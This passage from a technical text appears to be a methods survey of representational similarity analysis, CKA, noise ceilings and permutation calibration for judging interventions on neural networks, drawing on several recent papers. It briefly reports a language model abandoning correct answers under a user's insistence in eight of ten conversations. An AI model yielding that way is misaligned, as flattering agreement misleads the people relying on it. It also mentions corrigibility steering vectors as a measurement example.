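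That arrangement required the researchers to know the ordinary network's distances in advance, so it is unlikely to arise by accident. In a further experiment they used only the hierarchy of categories, placing the pixels for living things near one another, those for faces nearer still, and so on. The resulting network's matrix correlated with recordings from human visual cortex as strongly as the matrix of a network trained on natural images did. Placing the pixels at random gave a lower correlation. Real features such as colour and texture may follow the same hierarchy, so the problem could plausibly occur in ordinary datasets, though Dujmović and colleagues say that the experiment does not show which published results are affected.

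The same thing could happen in an intervention study. Fine-tuning might teach a network a shortcut like the pixel. If all the test images contain the shortcut, rho between the dissimilarity matrices from before and after fine-tuning could still be high. Testing the same network on images without the shortcut would reveal the change.

Some researchers would reply that a representation consists of the relations among its contents, so two networks with the same distances represent the images in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues accept this as a philosophical position but point out that the score still changes with the test images. They also defend a narrower use of representational similarity analysis, in which a researcher builds a matrix from an explicit hypothesis, such as that brightness determines the distances, and tests how well it fits. This is safer than inferring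 a shared mechanism from the agreement of two complex systems.

### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, so almost any first layer, trained or not, will give them similar activations. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, tested how much such resemblance between inputs affects the measured similarity of networks, using ResNet-18, an image classifier. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to all the weights of a trained one, with a different draw for each, and compared them with each other. They also compared the trained network with a fine-tuned version of it. Both comparisons used 20 small photographs and centred kernel alignment, a relative of representational similarity analysis described below.

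| First-layer similarity | Uncorrected | After removing input similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and its fine-tuned version | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Without the correction, the two networks with ruined weights look more alike than the two related ones. An early layer can therefore score 0.99 even after an intervention destroys everything the network has learned.

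The correction uses a third matrix of distances between the raw inputs. Cui and colleagues find the multiple of this matrix that best fits each network's dissimilarity matrix, subtract it, and compare the remainders. For representational similarity analysis, they make this comparison with Spearman's rho.

Partial correlation is a close relative that needs only the three rank correlations. If ρ_ab is the correlation between the matrices before and after, and ρ_ac and ρ_bc are their correlations with the input matrix, the partial correlation is

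(ρ_ab - ρ_ac ρ_bc)/√((1 - ρ_ac²)(1 - ρ_bc²))

Suppose rho between the dissimilarity matrices from before and after the intervention is 0.80. If each matrix has a correlation of 0.50 with the input matrix, the partial correlation controlling for the input matrix is 0.73, so most of the agreement remains. If each correlation with the input matrix is 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.28, and input similarity accounts for most of the agreement.

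To test the correction, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the source of the images in the 20-photograph experiment. They counted how many of the 50 pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. When the random networks were made by adding noise, uncorrected representational similarity analysis picked out 18% of the trained pairs in the first block of layers and none in the second. The corrected version picked out all of them in both blocks, but none from the third block on. Networks trained on different photographs may really differ in later layers, so this result doesn't establish whether the correction works there.

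The correction also requires a researcher to know what to correct for. Pixel distances are an obvious choice for photographs. For text, a researcher might use word overlap or the distances between the embeddings at the start of the residual stream, and these could give different answers. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that any statistical method can remove all such confounds, because nobody knows the full list for rich inputs. The correction can also remove something the network uses, since a network may rely on similarity that was already present in the input.

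### Large features and useful features

Distances give more weight to features that vary a lot, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose four questions have the activations (10, 1), (10, -1), (-10, 1) and (-10, -1). The first coordinate represents the topic and the second represents the correct answer. The frozen readout uses only the second.

| Intervention | Rho, Euclidean distances | Information left for the readout |
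|---|---|---|
| Set the answer coordinate to zero | 0.87 | None |
| Set the topic coordinate to zero | 0.00 | All of it |

Based on rho, a researcher would conclude that the first intervention was mild and the second drastic. Kendall's tau is the more conservative measure here because the first intervention creates tied distances, but tau is 0.53 for the first intervention and 0 for the second, so it still ranks them in the wrong order.

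Ranking coordinates limits the influence of one large coordinate because it is only one item among many. In a dissimilarity matrix, the large coordinate contributes to every distance before the distances are ranked, so ranking does not limit its influence in the same way. Removing a large direction first, or computing distances only along directions that affect the output, again requires evidence about what the later layers use.

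### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the main alternative. In its usual linear form, it starts from tables K₁ and K₂ of the inner products between activations, and subtracts the averages of their rows and columns, an operation written with a matrix H. CKA is the cosine between the two resulting tables:

CKA = tr(K₁HK₂H)/√(tr(K₁HK₁H) × tr(K₂HK₂H))

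Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Like rho with Euclidean distances, CKA ignores rotations, uniform shifts and uniform scaling, so it also gives 1 for the tenfold shrinkage. But CKA does not use ranks, so it is less sensitive than rho to small changes that reorder the distances. In the second four-input case, it stays above 0.96 while rho is -1. Large features dominate CKA more than they dominate rho, because inner products grow with the square of the activations. Erasing the answer coordinate in the last example leaves CKA at 0.99995.

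### Twenty-one emotions in twelve small models

These issues combine in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), a single-author preprint that covers six families of language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. From each family, Jeong used a base model and an instruct version, which its developers trained further to follow instructions. Jeong gave every model short passages about people feeling one of 20 emotions, such as anger or gratitude, plus neutral passages. For each of the 21 categories, Jeong averaged the activations at the last token, then subtracted the average over all categories. Jeong then computed the cosine similarity between each of the 210 pairs of resulting vectors in a model, and used Spearman's rho to compare these similarities between two models.

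Among the instruct models of five families, rho ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. Between base and instruct versions within these families, rho was 0.92 to 0.985, so the further training barely changed the order of the similarities. Jeong concludes that the five families arrange the emotions in nearly the same way.

Some caution is needed in interpreting these correlations. Eight of the 21 categories are clearly pleasant (blissful, calm, enthusiastic, grateful, happy, hopeful, loving and proud). If two models agreed only in separating these eight from the other thirteen, rho could reach about 0.75. The values near 0.9 must reflect more than this split, but the lowest ones need not. Correlations within the pleasant or unpleasant emotions would show whether the models agree on finer distinctions, but Jeong does not report them. All the models also read the same passages, and those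 about anger and hostility probably share vocabulary. Similar wording could therefore explain part of the agreement, and the paper does not test this against a matrix built from the wording alone.

Jeong also compared two models that behave differently. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up its correct answer in eight of ten conversations and Llama 3.2 3B in two of ten. Llama also followed formatting rules better, scoring 0.85 to Qwen's 0.61. Yet rho between their emotion tables was 0.81. Jeong infers that the behavioural differences arise outside the emotion representation. This may be right, but neither test involves emotion, so there was little reason to expect the tables to differ. Jeong acknowledges that the comparison covers only one pair of models.

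### A model that resembles none of the others

The base version of Gemma-3 1B, from the sixth family, had a rho of only 0.17 to 0.25 with every other model, including 0.19 with its instruct version. Its activations are extremely anisotropic, with an average cosine of 0.997 between unrelated neutral sentences. Jeong regards the model's emotion table as mostly noise, and recommends reporting anisotropy with every rho and distrusting comparisons where that average cosine exceeds 0.95.

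The cosines in this table have a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 in the five other families. That is what one would expect if the vectors varied along only about nine directions, which points to a few dominant directions, as in the crowded encoders that Parupudi studied. Evenly spread noise does not fit well, because in a model with 1,152 coordinates it would give a standard deviation of about 0.03. A shared offset cannot be the direct cause, because Jeong subtracted the average over emotions before computing any cosines. The dominant directions may themselves be a numerical fault, since the model's activations stop being valid numbers from about layer 12 when it runs at 16-bit precision, and Jeong took the vectors from layer 9.

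The choice of layer adds some uncertainty for all the models. Jeong used the layer where the 21 centred vectors had the lowest average cosine, reasoning that the emotions are most separate there. But centred vectors add up to zero, so if they all have the same length, their average cosine is exactly -1/20 however they are arranged, which is the lowest possible average for 21 vectors. The criterion therefore mostly favours layers where the vectors have similar lengths.

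Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a baseline from each matrix and dividing by the standard deviation of its entries, but then realised that this cannot change the rank correlation, because the entries stay in the same order. It does not change the Pearson correlation either.

Centring the activation vectors before computing cosines is different, because it changes each angle by a different amount. Take the activations (1, 1), (4, 3) and (1, 2), whose mean is (2, 2):

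| Pair | One minus cosine | Same, minus 0.01 and divided by 0.1 | One minus cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.010 | 0.00 | 1.949 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.051 | 0.41 | 0.293 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.106 | 0.96 | 1.894 |

Rescaling the table does not change the order of its entries. Centring the vectors makes the closest pair the most distant, and rho between the tables computed before and after centring is -0.5. Dujmović and colleagues cite Ramirez, who found the same effect in the analysis of brain activity, where centring could make clearly distinct matrices correlate highly, or the reverse.

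Adding a steering vector of (2, 2) to the centred activations (-1, -1), (2, 1) and (-1, 0) restores the original activations. Rho is -0.5 with cosine distances and 1 with Euclidean distances.

### Sensitivity to precision and extraction method

For the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong also obtained emotion vectors by having the models write stories about each emotion, and recorded activations halfway through the writing. An earlier study by Jeong had used this method with 8-bit numbers, which save memory but round more coarsely than 16-bit ones. The table gives rho between two emotion tables from the same model:

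| What differs | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories, both at 16 bits | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Settings of the story method, such as prompts, layer and token position | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, same story method | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16 bits or writing at 8 bits | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Nearly all of these values are far below the correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between different models given the same passages. Changing how a model is measured can therefore affect the result more than switching to a different model. The second row is the least certain, because the paper's text gives 8-bit numbers for one of the runs and a figure caption gives 16-bit. Only 16-bit numbers fit the reported values.

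Jeong attributes the third row to precision, but the 8-bit and 16-bit activations may come from different texts. The models wrote their own stories, and a small rounding difference can change one word and then the rest of the story. There were also probably only about five distinct stories per emotion. Jeong describes 50, ten from each of five prompts, but the models always chose the most probable next token, which normally produces the same story every time from the same prompt. For Mistral, changing both the method and the precision gives a higher rho (0.409) than changing the method alone (0.091), which also suggests that the story-based tables are unstable.

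Representational similarity analysis assumes that both dissimilarity matrices describe the same inputs, but in the story experiments only the emotion labels were the same. Running the fixed passages at both precisions would show how much rounding alone changes the matrix.

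## Baselines, noise and chance levels

Suppose that after an intervention the average before-and-after cosine at some layer is 0.95, and rho between the two dissimilarity matrices is 0.6. Neither number is high or low in itself. In Jeong's study of emotion vectors, two ways of measuring one model often agreed less than two different models did, so a low score may reflect the measurement more than any change in the network. Researchers can judge a score against four reference points:

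| Reference point | How to obtain it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated inputs | Compute the cosine between different inputs in the untouched network | The score of activations that have nothing particular in common |
| Repeated measurement | Measure the untouched network again with other prompts, samples or seeds | The highest score that the noise allows (noise ceiling) |
| Random intervention | Make a random change of the same dose at the same place | The effect of any change of that size |
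| Shuffled inputs | Pair each input before the intervention with a different input after it | The score expected by chance (permutation null) |

### Unrelated inputs

The first reference point is the average cosine between different test inputs in the untouched network, taken over all pairs at the same layer and token position as the before-and-after score. If this baseline is b, a cosine of s is (s - b)/(1 - b) of the way from unrelated to identical. With a baseline of 0.90, a cosine of 0.95 is halfway. With the 0.016 that Parupudi measured for all-mpnet-base, it is 95% of the way. RoBERTa's baseline was 0.954, so a cosine of 0.95 there would be slightly below the average for unrelated sentences.

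An intervention can push the score below the baseline without erasing the differences between inputs. In the earlier example, activations have a shared offset of squared length 99 and individual parts of squared length 1, so unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.99. Adding a steering vector of length 5 lowers the before-and-after cosine to 0.894. The shuffled comparison, between one input before steering and a different input after it, gives 99/(10 × √125) = 0.885. Each steered activation is therefore still closer to its own original than to any other input's original, even though steering moved it further than the usual distance between inputs. The shuffled comparison thus helps distinguish a common shift from a loss of information about the input.

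### Random interventions of the same dose

A researcher can test whether a steering vector for corrigibility does anything that an arbitrary vector would not by adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer and positions. The useful comparison is at later layers, because the cosine at the insertion layer depends mainly on the length of the added vector. If the cosine at layer 20 is 0.95 for the steering vector and ranges from 0.94 to 0.97 for 99 random vectors, the steering vector's score is typical of a vector of that length. If all 99 random vectors instead give cosines above 0.95, the steering vector has the lowest of 100 scores, which would happen 1% of the time if it were also a random draw.

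Random vectors with no preferred direction may be too weak a control. A steering vector built from activations probably lies partly along high-variance directions. Aparin and Gaintseva found that changes along these directions do more damage, so the steering vector could have a larger effect than a random vector for that reason alone.

A stricter control is the average of the same activation differences used for the steering vector, but with the signs of exactly half of them, chosen at random, reversed. This cancels whatever all the differences share, including the behaviour, but keeps the directions along which they vary. The control then needs rescaling to the steering vector's length, or it would be a weaker intervention. For example, if 50 differences of length 1 have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, their ordinary average has a length of 0.34, while the average with half the signs reversed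 has a length of 0.13.

Other interventions need different controls. Removing a random direction from a 4,096-number activation takes away about 1/4,096 of its squared length, and the cosine between the original and the result is 0.9999. A fair control for removal should therefore use directions that account for as much of the activation's squared length as the direction under study. For fine-tuning, the researcher can train on unrelated data until the weights have moved as far as they did in the original fine-tuning.

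### Repeated measurements and the noise ceiling

Running the same network twice on the same input gives the same activations, apart from rounding, so the researcher has to choose what to vary between repeats. Each kind of repeat has its own noise ceiling. A claim about how a model represents corrigibility should hold for other wordings of the questions, so the natural repeat uses paraphrases. To test a claim about the effects of a fine-tuning method, the researcher would instead repeat the training with other random seeds.

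Neuroscientists usually estimate the ceiling from differences between people. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* computes a lower bound by correlating each participant's dissimilarity matrix with the average matrix of all the others. The upper bound uses the average of all participants, which includes that participant's own noise and so makes the agreement too high. In a simulation with 12 subjects, Nili and colleagues found that the true model scored between the two bounds, as it should.

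The same calculation works for repeated measurements of a network. If any two repeats have a correlation of 0.6, a noise-free matrix would have a correlation of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with a single repeat. With five repeats, the expected bounds on this value are 0.72 and 0.82, and with twenty they narrow to 0.76 and 0.79.

This ceiling applies when only one of the two matrices is noisy. When both are single noisy measurements, the ceiling on rho is 0.6 itself. But researchers usually run the same prompts before and after an intervention, so the quirks of the wording affect both matrices alike. The ceiling for that comparison is 1, because an intervention with no effect would leave the matrix unchanged. The 0.6 ceiling applies only when a researcher compares one wording before the intervention with another wording after it.

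### Correcting rho for noise

The reliability of a matrix is the share of the variance among its entries that is not noise. The correlation between two repeats estimates it. Noise that is independent in the two matrices does not change their covariance on average, but it widens the spread of each, which lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

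Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities corrects it for noise. If both reliabilities are 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.72 corresponds to a true one of 0.72/0.8 = 0.90. Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. It is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations, where the error in this example is less than 0.01 if the values are normally distributed.

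The correction fails when the two matrices share noise, as they do when the prompts are the same. With reliabilities of 0.8, an observed rho of 0.95 would become 1.19, which is impossible, while an observed 0.72 would become 0.90, which looks reasonable but would be just as wrong. The correction is also unstable when reliability is low. With estimated reliabilities of 0.2, an observed 0.15 becomes 0.75, but if the true reliabilities are 0.3, it should be 0.5. The repeats used to estimate reliability must also contain the noise that separates the two matrices, so reliability across random seeds cannot correct for differences in wording.

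Researchers disagree on whether to report scores corrected for noise. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, compared language models' representations of image captions with brain recordings of people looking at the images. They divided their rank correlations by the noise ceiling to make brain regions comparable. But in a second analysis, which predicted brain activity directly, they did not divide by the explainable variance, because this can confuse data quality with effect size. Readers can do the division themselves if a paper reports both the raw rho and the ceiling.

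### Why 210 distances are not 210 observations

A set of 21 inputs, such as Jeong's emotion categories, has 210 pairwise distances. The textbook p-value for rho is calculated as if these were 210 independent observations, but every input contributes to 20 of them. If one input is unusual in both matrices, 20 distances agree because of that one input. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, point out that because of this dependence, researchers can't use the standard methods to draw conclusions that hold for new inputs.

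The error can be very large. Suppose each of 21 inputs has its own remoteness value, and the distance between two inputs is the sum of their values. The Pearson correlation between two such tables of 210 distances then exactly equals the correlation between the two lists of 21 values. For a correlation of 0.25, the textbook p-value is about 0.0003 with 210 observations and 0.27 with 21. Most real distance matrices are less extreme, but how much less depends on the data, so no fixed number of observations gives the correct p-value in every case.

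### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids the problem by shuffling inputs instead of distances. The researcher leaves one matrix alone, puts the inputs of the other in random order, moves its rows and columns together to match, and recomputes rho. After K shuffles,

p = (number of shuffles with a rho at least as high as the observed one + 1)/(K + 1)

*Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* uses this formula with 5,000 shuffles. Adding 1 counts the observed order as one of the possible orders, so p can never be zero.

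In the earlier example with inputs at 1, 2, 4 and 8, dividing all activations by ten gave a rho of 1 over six distances. The correct p-value is 1/24 = 0.042, because the four inputs have 24 possible orders and only the original one gives a rho of 1. The textbook p-value of 1/720 = 0.0014 is wrong because it counts all 720 orders of the six distances, and reordering the four inputs can produce only 24 of them. Shuffling the six distances freely would reproduce this error.

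The test is useful whenever a table compares pairs. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether people who judge images alike also have similar brain responses to them. Their eight participants form 28 pairs, so they shuffled the participants 10,000 times.

In intervention studies, a small p-value from this test is not very informative. The null hypothesis is that the two matrices are unrelated, but almost any altered network still responds to its inputs in a related way, as even the networks with ruined weights did in Cui and colleagues' experiment. It is usually more informative to check whether a rho of, say, 0.6 is lower than a random intervention of the same dose would produce.

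### Resampling the inputs

A researcher can estimate the margin of error for a rho of 0.6 with the bootstrap, which draws inputs at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size. The researcher computes rho for many such sets, and the spread of these values estimates how much rho would vary with new inputs. Because some inputs are drawn more than once, a few pairs match an input with itself and have a distance of zero in both matrices. With 21 inputs, this affects about 10 of the 210 pairs on average. These pairs share the lowest ranks in both matrices, which is enough to raise a rho of 0 to about 0.14, according to the earlier formula for categories. Schütt and colleagues leave out these pairs, and they confirmed in simulations that the remaining pairs give a good estimate of the variability.

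The study of scenes avoids self-pairs by repeatedly drawing 90% of the inputs without replacement. These subsets overlap so much that their scores vary too little. For a simple average, the spread of the scores is only a third of the true standard error, so it needs rescaling before it can be used as a standard error.

The researcher can also use the same resampled sets to compare two interventions, such as a steering vector and a random vector, by computing rho for both on each set and looking at the spread of the difference. Unusual inputs in a set move both scores in the same direction, which makes the comparison more precise.

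Some experiments have two sources of variation, such as 50 questions and five fine-tuning seeds. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose seeds contribute a variance of 2, questions 3, and noise 1, for a true total of 6. Resampling seeds alone gives 2 + 1 = 3, resampling questions alone gives 3 + 1 = 4, and resampling both gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Doubling the sum of the first two results and subtracting the third gives 2 × 7 - 8 = 6, the correct total. Their full method also adjusts slightly for the number of seeds and questions. They developed it for people and images, and tested it on simulated data from deep networks and on brain recordings from mice and humans.

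### How width and layer searches inflate scores

Chance levels can differ from one network to another, which makes it hard to compare raw scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined two causes, the width of the representations and the number of layers in the search. They showed that the chance level of CKA grows with the number of coordinates d relative to the number of inputs n. For two unrelated representations made of independent random numbers, their formulas give a chance level of roughly d/(d + n - 1):

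| Inputs | Coordinates | Approximate CKA between unrelated representations |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 128 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 4,096 | 0.99 |

With 50 questions and activations as wide as those of Llama 2 7B Chat, a CKA of 0.99 could be due to chance alone. CKA compares two tables of inner products between inputs, and the diagonal of each table holds each input's inner product with itself. When coordinates far outnumber inputs, the diagonal entries are much larger than the rest in both tables, so the tables look alike whatever the inputs are. This inflation is usually smaller for real activations than for random numbers, because real activations share directions. Representational similarity analysis leaves out the diagonal, and its chance level stayed near zero at every width in Gröger and colleagues' simulations.

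The second cause also affects rho. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around zero, the highest would typically be a little over three standard deviations above zero. If chance scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a highest rho of 0.3 is unremarkable. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effect, but deeper models still have an advantage because they have more pairs.

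### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

To correct for both causes, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one representation K times and recompute the score each time. They put the observed score among the shuffled ones and take the value 95% of the way up the list as a threshold, t. The calibrated score is

(s - t)/(1 - t)

if the observed score s exceeds t, and 0 otherwise. An observed score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, and 0.56 if it is 0.10. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. In their simulations, unrelated representations scored above zero no more than 5% of the time, and for CKA the results closely matched an existing correction derived specifically for that measure.

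When a researcher reports the score of the best layer pair, the shuffled baseline has to include the same search over pairs. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recompute the score for every layer pair, and record the highest. They then compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then choosing the best one does not work, because the choice inflates the score again.

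Intervention studies need the same precaution. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13. A random vector's effect would also be largest at some layer, so a fair control has to test each random vector at every layer and compare its largest effect with the steering vector's.

The calibration assumes that, if the representations were unrelated, every pairing of inputs would be equally likely. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped inputs violate this assumption and call for shuffles that respect the groups. In the earlier example with 25 animals and 25 vehicles, agreement on the two categories alone gave a rho of 0.75. Shuffling all 50 inputs puts the chance level near 0, while shuffling only within each category puts it near 0.75. An observed rho of 0.80 is far above the first level but barely above the second.

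### Which claims of convergence survived

Gröger and colleagues used their method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between models of images and models of text. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with matching texts, and took the best layer pair each time. The table gives the correlation between the language models' ability and the similarity scores:

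| Similarity measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for the diagonal | 0.65 | -0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity, after rotating one representation onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Share of ten nearest neighbours in common | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend towards global similarity largely disappears, while more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours. They found no such increase in agreement on how close the neighbours are. "Largely disappears" is a little strong for correlations of 0.45 and 0.39, though the corrected version of CKA supports it. The similarity itself remained, with all 204 pairs still significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. Their list of trends does not include representational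 similarity analysis, so the result does not show whether rho between dissimilarity matrices rises with ability.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the division into local and global. It argues that the shared-neighbour measure differs from CKA in two ways, since it is local and also ignores the size of distances. To separate these two differences, the paper introduces a global measure that also ignores the size of distances. This measure builds a minimum spanning tree for each representation, which is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two trees share. The paper uses 500 shuffles per model pair and repeats the search for the best layer pair for each shuffle.

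After calibration, shared links increased with ability much as shared neighbours did, and the two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. This is weaker evidence for global agreement than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not span long distances.

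For their second result, they compared distances by giving each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts the weight to 0.39, 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. Some decline was inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. More importantly, scores also rose less steeply with ability as the weighting became stricter. Both papers therefore find that models agree better on which inputs belong together than on exact distances.

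### A score above chance

Calibration can show that two representations correspond more closely than shuffled ones would, but not that the correspondence matters to behaviour, because the shuffles never involve the model's answers. In the earlier example with a topic coordinate and an answer coordinate, erasing the answer coordinate left a rho of 0.87, even though it removed everything the readout used. In a larger set of questions built the same way, that rho would be far above the permutation null and would stay high after calibration.

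## How representation and behaviour can come apart

It is natural to conclude from a before-and-after cosine of 0.99 that the network will go on behaving much as it did. The argument has four premises:

1. The cosine similarity between the activation before and after the intervention is close to 1.
2. If so, the edit is small compared with the activation.
3. The frozen readout weighs all directions alike, so the effect of an edit on the output depends only on the edit's size.
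4. A small change in the output rarely changes the answer.

The first premise is a measurement. The second fails if the intervention mainly changes the activation's length, as doubling does, but a researcher can check this by comparing the lengths. The fourth fails for close decisions, which a researcher can check by looking at the gap between the top two answers' scores. The third premise is the serious problem because it is false in general and can't be tested with either cosine similarity or rho.

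### A readout that uses one coordinate

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the frozen readout answers "yes" if the first is positive and "no" if it is negative.

| Before | After | Cosine similarity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 10) | (-0.1, 10) | 0.9998 | Changes from yes to no |
| (1, 0) | (1, 10) | 0.10 | Stays yes |

The second edit is fifty times as long as the first, but it has no effect because it lies entirely along a direction that the readout does not depend on.

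How close the first decision was depends on the readout's weights, so a first coordinate of only 0.1 doesn't show that it was close or that the fourth premise is at fault. If the score for "yes" is 1,000 times the first coordinate, the edit takes the score from 100 to -100.

For a readout like this, which takes the sign of the inner product with a fixed direction, there is an exact threshold. Let c be the size of the cosine between that direction and the original activation, ignoring its sign. The activation then makes an angle of arcsin(c) with the boundary between the two answers, and the answer cannot change if the intervention turns the activation by less than this. In terms of the before-and-after cosine:

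- above √(1 - c²), the answer certainly stays the same
- below -√(1 - c²), the answer certainly changes
- in between, either can happen

For (0.1, 10), c is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.99995, so a cosine of 0.9998 was too low. The threshold falls to 0.995 for c = 0.1 and 0.87 for c = 0.5.

The same rule applies to a choice between answers (A) and (B) at the last layer of a transformer with RMSNorm, provided the model adds no constants to its token scores. The difference between the two scores is then a positive multiple of the activation's inner product with one fixed direction. In 4,096 dimensions, c may well be small, and c = 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.9987. The threshold also varies from question to question, so an average cosine over 50 questions does not guarantee that any single answer stays the same. At earlier layers the readout is not linear, so there is no such simple threshold.

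Cosine similarity and rho can both be close to 1 even when an intervention makes every answer wrong. For example, four inputs might have the activations (0.1, 10), (0.1, -10), (-0.1, 10) and (-0.1, -10), where "yes" is correct for the first two and "no" for the others. An intervention that reverses the sign of every first coordinate reflects the whole set, which leaves all distances and angles between inputs unchanged. Rho between the dissimilarity matrices is therefore exactly 1 and every before-and-after cosine is 0.9998, but accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

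In Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiment, language models also responded unequally to different directions at the same cosine.

### One function, many representations

In these examples the readout stays fixed. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines how far a network's function determines its representation when all the weights can vary. It uses two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough for exact results. The first layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden activation, and the second multiplies that by W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q.

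For example, suppose three inputs have the hidden activations (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the readout adds the two coordinates, so the outputs are 0, 2 and 1. If the first layer is changed to also add twice the second coordinate to the first, and the readout is changed to subtract the second coordinate from the first, the hidden activations become (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), but the outputs are still 0, 2 and 1.

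| Pair of inputs | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.24 | 1 |

Rho between the two sets of distances is -1, although the networks compute the same function. It is even easier to get identical representations and different outputs, by keeping the original hidden activations and changing only the readout.

Braun and colleagues proved that a network can reach the lowest possible training error with almost any hidden activations. As an example, they used a task in which a network learns where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a hierarchy of categories. They found an optimal network whose hidden activations form an elephant when displayed as an image. The similarities between items in that network were unrelated to the hierarchy.

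The structure becomes more constrained if the weights must meet a further condition. The paper distinguishes four types of solution, all with the lowest training error:

| Type of solution | What it also keeps as small as possible | Distances between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The overall map W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | The hidden activations and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
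| Minimum weight-norm | W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

In the last two types, the representation can still rotate, but the distances between items cannot change. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. In the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm solution placed items close together if they were close in the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm solution mixed the hierarchy with similarities between the raw inputs. So two task-specific networks that compute the same function can still have a correlation below 1 between their dissimilarity matrices if they are of different types.

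### Why noise in the weights makes a difference

Adding noise ξ to the input changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, which depends only on the product W₂W₁ and so is the same for every choice of Q. A smaller overall map, as in the least-squares solutions, makes the output more robust to this noise. Accuracy on new data also depends only on the product, so requiring either robustness or accuracy leaves the hidden structure nearly arbitrary.

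Noise in the weights acts on each layer separately. If N₁ and N₂ are the disturbances to the two matrices, the output is

(W₂ + N₂)(W₁ + N₁)x = W₂W₁x + N₂W₁x + W₂N₁x + N₂N₁x

The second term on the right grows with the hidden activations W₁x, and the third grows with the readout weights W₂. With the noise suitably scaled, the part of the expected error that depends on the choice of network is proportional to the sum of all squared hidden activations and squared readout weights. For the three inputs above, this gives:

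| Network | Hidden activations | Readout weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Altered | (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) | (1, -1) | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Most robust | (0, 0), (1.34, 0), (0.67, 0) | (1.50, 0) | 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 |

All three networks give the outputs 0, 2 and 1. The most robust one places the inputs on a line, at distances proportional to the differences between their outputs. The line can point in any direction, but any other set of distances would make the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. This may help explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations, since common training methods also favour small weights.

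Braun and colleagues then tested whether nonlinear networks have the same freedom. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights, which gave it a task-specific representation. Next, they adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment kept the predicted digit the same for every training image but did not preserve the scores behind the predictions.

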